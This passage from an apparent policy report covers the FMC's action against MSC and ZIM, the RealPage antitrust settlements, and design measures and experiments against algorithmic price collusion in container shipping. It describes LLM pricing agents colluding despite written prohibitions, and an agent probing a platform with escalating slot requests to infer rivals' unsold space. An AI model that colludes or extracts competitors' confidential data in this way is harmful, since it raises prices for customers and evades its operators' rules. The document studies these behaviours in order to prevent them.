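The two lines had filed a cooperation agreement in November 2024, which took effect on 9 January 2025. The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC)'s *MSC/ZIM Cooperative Working Agreement* describes one jointly run service between Asia and the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, and exchanges of space on five others. The FMC gave it the same level of monitoring as the alliances. But the lines had already signed a much broader master agreement in September 2024, which they amended twice in May 2025 and never filed.

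MarineLink's *FMC Questions MSC, ZIM Over Shipping Agreement Disclosures* (2026) reports that the master agreement covered slot allocation, schedules, port rotations and network design. The FMC is particularly concerned about a right of first refusal that applied when a line changed the number of services it ran. It thinks this may have let the lines manage capacity together, a power their filed agreement did not include.

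In March 2026 the lines described their cooperation to the FMC as "informal, limited, and conducted primarily through ad hoc communications", according to *MSC and Zim Could Face FMC Civil Penalties Over Non-Disclosed Agreements* (The Maritime Executive, 2026). In July, FMC staff told them that their reports on blank and delayed sailings had been late, inaccurate or incomplete. Some of the reports carried backdated filing dates. The lines disclosed the master agreement only at a meeting in September 2026, two years after signing it.

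The FMC is also examining whether the lines changed their network before they were allowed to. Their ships began calling at Vizhinjam in India as early as February 2026, but they did not file the corresponding amendment until 15 June.

The lines blamed the reporting problems on operational difficulties and unclear requirements, among other things, and told the FMC that they were improving. gCaptain's *FMC Launches Enforcement Action Against MSC and ZIM Over Undisclosed Shipping Agreement* (2026) reports that the FMC believes any violations may have been "knowing and willful". The FMC has not found that a violation occurred. The lines have until 2 February 2027 to respond, and the FMC plans to decide by 1 July, though it can extend that deadline.

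Even without a violation, the case shows a weakness in screening. A capacity screen would have used the same blank-sailing reports that staff found deficient. An independent record of ships' positions could correct some of those reports, but it would not reveal a right of first refusal. The FMC took two years to learn of a written contract between two lines it was monitoring closely, and a pattern learned by two agents would leave no contract to disclose.

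### Screening in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The CMA said in March 2026 that it was screening for algorithmic collusion. It uses machine learning and AI agents alongside older methods, and has developed the expertise to investigate pricing systems, including how people use them. It treats the results as one part of the evidence, not as a substitute for legal and economic analysis. The CMA has not published the screens or their error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how well the screens would work on freight.

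The CMA also relies on insiders. It offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and firms that report their own part in exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm can now apply for leniency. These incentives work only if someone knows about the collusion. They could expose managers who use a vendor to share data, but they would do little to detect separately run agents that had learned to collude without anyone noticing.

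According to the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), authorities in the EU and China do not have access to the same detailed, confidential data from shipping alliances as it does. The FMC regularly discusses the industry with its EU and UK counterparts, but its reports are designed to monitor agreements on US routes. On routes between Asia and Europe, public rates, ship positions and complaints from shippers could give the European Commission grounds to investigate. However, the general rate increases it investigated in the past were announced publicly, and an agent's reactions to another's confidential rates would not be visible in public.

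## How platforms and agents can be designed to reduce the risk

Investigators often learn of collusion only after customers have paid higher prices. Designers can act earlier by removing something that collusion depends on, such as a clear view of rivals' rates or a threat of retaliation. But shipping lines also need current data and joint schedules to run shared ships well, and most of these measures make that harder.

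### What a platform sends back

Publishing only average rates hides one shipping line's rate cut fairly well on a route with ten lines, but it hides nothing in a two-member alliance like Gemini, because each partner can work out the other's rate from the average and its own.

If a platform delays the data it shares, rivals take longer to notice undercutting and retaliate. In the earlier example, with a 5 percent chance each week that something other than undercutting ends the high rate, the lines could sustain that rate only if they noticed undercutting within ten weeks. A three-month delay would protect shippers, but a one-month delay would not. If the lines expected the high rate to last, even a delay of several years might not be enough. Some data also cannot be delayed, because terminals need current arrival data to assign cranes.

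For daily operations, a platform can use detailed, current data but send each line only the answer it needs. If a line asks for 50 more slots, the platform can confirm them without showing which partner released them or how many remain. An agent could get around this by asking for 50 slots, then 100, then 150, until the platform refused, to learn how much space the others had failed to sell. Binding requests would discourage such probing but also make honest enquiries riskier.

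Someone still has to hold the detailed data, and an independent operator is safer than one the lines own, because owners can change what the system shows them. Independence alone is not enough, since RealPage was separate from the landlords it advised. The operator should also give no price advice and earn a fee per container, so that it gains nothing from scarcity. The lines could no longer check for themselves whether the operator had divided the slots fairly, so they would probably want an outside auditor.

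### The RealPage settlement

The US government's settlement with RealPage contains detailed rules for software that handles rivals' data. The table summarises the main terms in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) and gives possible adaptations for a shipping regulator.

| | Rule for RealPage | Possible rule for shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a price | No private data from competing owners, with narrow exceptions | A pricing agent uses only its own line's data and public data |
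| Training the model | Competitors' data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Competitors' rates come only from expired contracts |
| Geographic detail | No finer than a state for three existing models, or the whole country for others | No estimates for individual ports |
| Showing data to clients | No competitor's private data, however old or aggregated, with one narrow exception | No display of partners' figures in pricing software |
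| Supply | The software may not lower the target number of leases | The software may not lower the number of slots a line aims to sell |
| Overrides | No obstacles to rejecting a price and no rewards for accepting one | The same |

The 12-month limit is based on typical U.S. rental leases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7 percent of leases run longer. It also stresses that such limits depend on the industry. Twelve months might suit annual freight contracts, but multi-year contracts would need a longer limit, and a shorter one might be enough for spot rates.

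One exception lets RealPage help a building with less than two years of its own data. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. A new shipping service could similarly use data from routes in another ocean. This would be less safe than for apartments, because the same few shipping lines compete on many routes and could retaliate on one route for a rate cut on another.

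By 1 May 2026, the government had told the court that the settlement resolved its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement later that month (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The summary of MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls the approval preliminary, but WSOC-TV also reports that the judge approved the final judgment. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case was still active.

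The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. A monitor will check compliance for at least three years, and the government can inspect the software's code. These terms can now serve as a legal model, but the court's approval does not show that they will lower rents. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in October 2026 in a separate case brought by renters (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

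In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute criticizes the judgment for letting RealPage keep collecting private data and letting a landlord enter what it knows about competitors. RealPage may use those entries when it recommends rents to that landlord. The institute also says RealPage may train its models on them, but the judgment forbids this.

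The institute's more serious objection is that shared pricing rules can raise rents without private data. If RealPage recommended a 20 percent increase to every landlord in a city, each could safely raise rents by 10 percent, knowing that competitors had probably received similar advice. In Harrington's model, a vendor could profit from doing this only if competitors adopted the software together.

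A later settlement with Willow Bridge, a property manager, directly addresses joint adoption. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), filed in July, would forbid the company from agreeing "expressly or tacitly" with another owner or manager to use a particular pricing product. It would also stop Willow Bridge's own software from pooling private data from buildings with different owners, even to train a model. But the company could use another vendor's product that met the looser RealPage terms, if the vendor certified that it met them. Alliance members have to choose a scheduling system together, but could choose their pricing software separately.

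### A port-arrival platform, field by field

Suppose a terminal runs a platform that assigns berths to ships from several container lines. Each line's scheduling agent sends data to the platform. The table shows one way to limit access.

| Data field | Who sees it, and when | What a rival's pricing agent could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's position and expected arrival | Everyone, continuously, since ships already broadcast their positions | Which services are late |
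| Earliest and latest acceptable arrival | Only the terminal's planning software, before the ship arrives | How much slack the line has, and whether it could add a port call |
| Containers to unload and load | The terminal, a few days ahead | How full the ship is, and whether the line may soon discount |
| Each partner's share of those containers | The independent operator that settles accounts, after loading; each line sees its own share | Which partner gained cargo, perhaps by undercutting |
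| Customer and final destination | Customs and the companies that handle the container, when they need it | Which customers changed lines |
| Port calls the line plans to cancel | The terminal and the line's partners, once it decides; everyone else when it tells customers | When space will be scarce enough to raise rates |
| Assigned berth time and length of stay | The lines sharing that ship, once the terminal sets them | Roughly how much cargo the ship will handle |
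| Number of ships waiting | Everyone, including shippers, each day | How much capacity congestion ties up |

The RealPage judgment treats data about a property as sensitive if someone could reasonably use them, alone or combined with data from other properties, to work out its supply, demand or prices. Applied to ships, this test would cover container counts, which reveal demand, and planned cancellations, which reveal supply, even though neither field contains a freight rate. It would not restrict ship positions, because anyone can already see them.

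Berth times can reveal a ship's load. If the terminal moves 120 containers an hour, a 20-hour stay implies about 2,400 moves. A rival that saw the whole berth plan in advance could make this estimate for every ship. The platform can therefore show the whole plan to the terminal, which needs it, and show each shipping line only the times for its own ships. Rivals can still work out the length of a stay from position signals once the ship has left, but the restriction protects the line in the days before departure, when it may be discounting its last slots.

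Planned cancellations are harder to handle because terminals need early notice to arrange labour and shippers need time to rebook. But if a line could announce a cancellation and withdraw it freely, it could use the announcement to propose a capacity cut, much as airlines used fares that were not yet on sale. A fee for reversing a cancellation would make this more expensive, but would also discourage lines from restoring a sailing when demand recovered.

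Ships shared by two lines remain the weak point, because each line can subtract its own containers from the ship's total to find the other's load. Hiding the other line's share doesn't prevent this unless the total is hidden too, but the company operating the ship needs that total to load it safely.

### Keeping scheduling apart from pricing

A shipping line that has to know its partner's load can still keep that figure from its pricing agent. To quote a rate, the agent needs the line's costs, its past bookings, the slots it has left on each sailing and public information about the market. It does not need the reason the line has those slots. Without the partner's load, the agent's forecast will be less accurate, so the line may leave some slots empty or sell others too cheaply.

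Scheduling and pricing have to be separated technically. If one LLM agent handled both, data on a partner's load could carry over into pricing through the agent's notes, even if the agent were instructed to ignore it. Two agents with separate memories and access rights would be safer, and an auditor could check their access logs.

A scheduling agent can still raise rates by restricting cargo space even if the data is kept separate. In the earlier example of three lines, an agent scored on the partners' combined profit would cancel a sailing that covered its costs. If it instead ran every sailing that covered its costs, it would add space until the rate fell to the unit cost of 30, leaving the lines no profit and little reason to join.

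A compromise is to give the scheduling agent no freight rates and tell it to carry the expected cargo as cheaply as possible, with some space to spare. If shippers book 80 units at a price of 70, a margin of one eighth raises capacity to 90 units, and competition to fill the extra space can bring the price down to 60. If the forecast is too high and shippers do not want the extra space, the lines waste 300.

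People could also review capacity cuts before they take effect. Even the OCEAN Alliance reported only about two cancelled sailings a week to the US regulator in 2025, so the workload would be small. The question reviewers have to answer matters more than their presence. In the example, a manager who considers whether the cancellation will increase the alliance's profit will approve it, while one who considers whether the ship would cover its own costs will reject it. If managers recorded their answers before each cancellation, a regulator could later compare them with the line's accounts. Cancellations caused by storms or port closures would need an exception, with review afterwards.

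### Written prohibitions and enforced rules

Telling agents not to collude is easy, but the evidence that it works is poor. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written prohibition with enforced public rules in the market-division game, where two firms each make two products. They tested three pairs of firms using the same model and three using different models, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

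In the first set, the agents had no rules, only the goal of maximising profit. In the second, their instructions banned colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a simple program watched the firms' public quantities for signs of collusion, such as high specialisation and simultaneous changes. It issued a warning first, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a temporary suspension. Every round, each agent received a notice with both firms' status and advice on how to return to good standing.

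Each run received a score from 0 to 4 based on how much more specialised the firms were, and how much more concentrated production was, than under one-round competition.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with a score of 4, "severe" collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

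Enforcement lowered the average score for all six pairs. Under the prohibition, the score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Each pair had only 15 runs under each set of rules, so chance may explain some of these differences.

The researchers argue that the prohibition failed because breaking it cost nothing. Their condition for deterrence is

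p × S ≥ extra profit from collusion

where p is the chance of punishment and S is the expected loss from it. In this game, each firm earns about 1,444 a round by competing and 1,800 by dividing the market, a gain of 356. A fine of 35 percent of 1,800 is 630, so it deters a firm only if the chance of a fine in each round is at least 57 percent. A fine of the full 1,800 needs a chance of only 20 percent. With a written prohibition alone, S is zero.

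The prohibition was also hard to follow. Agents had to maximise their own firm's profit without specialising while giving up other products. But some specialisation is normal under competition, since a competing firm in this market makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The agents had no way to tell how much specialisation was allowed. A clearer instruction might have worked better.

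The enforced rules combined that guidance with fines, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The program also checked for much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. Agents could improve their score by spreading production across both products while keeping the total low, which would not help customers. Total profit fell by 16 percent compared with no rules, but the fines themselves may account for some of that drop.

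These results support adding enforcement to written instructions, but shipping would need different rules. A penalty for specialisation would also penalise useful arrangements, such as Maersk running all of Gemini's shuttle services. The enforcer would also have to be independent, because a platform owned by the shipping lines would have to fine its own owners.

### Sellers who set their own prices

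A platform can also let its members set prices without an agent. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) models what happens when one seller in a colluding market does this. N sellers offer identical goods and have no costs, and the cheapest seller in each round wins every customer. Their agents hold the price at 1, the maximum, and none can gain much by changing its strategy. One seller then replaces its agent with a person who learns from experience. Over time, this person earns at least about as much as any single fixed price would have earned against the same rivals.

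With ten sellers charging 1, each earns 0.1 a round. Suppose the agents threaten to charge 0.1 forever if anyone undercuts. A seller who undercuts can earn only about 0.1 a round, no more than before, so the threat deters the other agents from undercutting. The person undercuts anyway, the agents carry out the threat, and the price drops to about 0.1.

More elaborate threats can keep the price higher. One agent can draw its price at random, so that the person still earns about 0.1 but customers pay more on average. The resulting price is about

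(1 + ln N) / N

which is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five and 0.33 with ten. Collina and colleagues prove that no threat can do much better than this in large markets if the person's firm had earned no more than the median seller. A single independent seller therefore makes a large difference on a route with ten lines but hardly any with two.

The average price falls further as more people set their own prices this way. With M such sellers, it is at most about M / e^(M−1), whatever the agents do, which gives 0.74 for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. This limit does not depend on how much their firms earned before.

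The result for one person has two exceptions. The price can stay close to 1 if the firm that switches was the most profitable, because the agents may never have threatened it strongly. It can also stay there, regardless of the number of sellers, if the agents recognise which seller has switched and adapt to it. LLM agents that read recent prices might be able to do this, so a platform should not reveal which members use agents.

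The model also assumes that people keep looking for better prices. A manager who copies the market rate, or follows the software's advice out of habit, would not have this effect. Using different AI models is an even less reliable substitute, since they sometimes collude as much as identical ones. In shipping, an independent line would also need spare slots for the customers it won.
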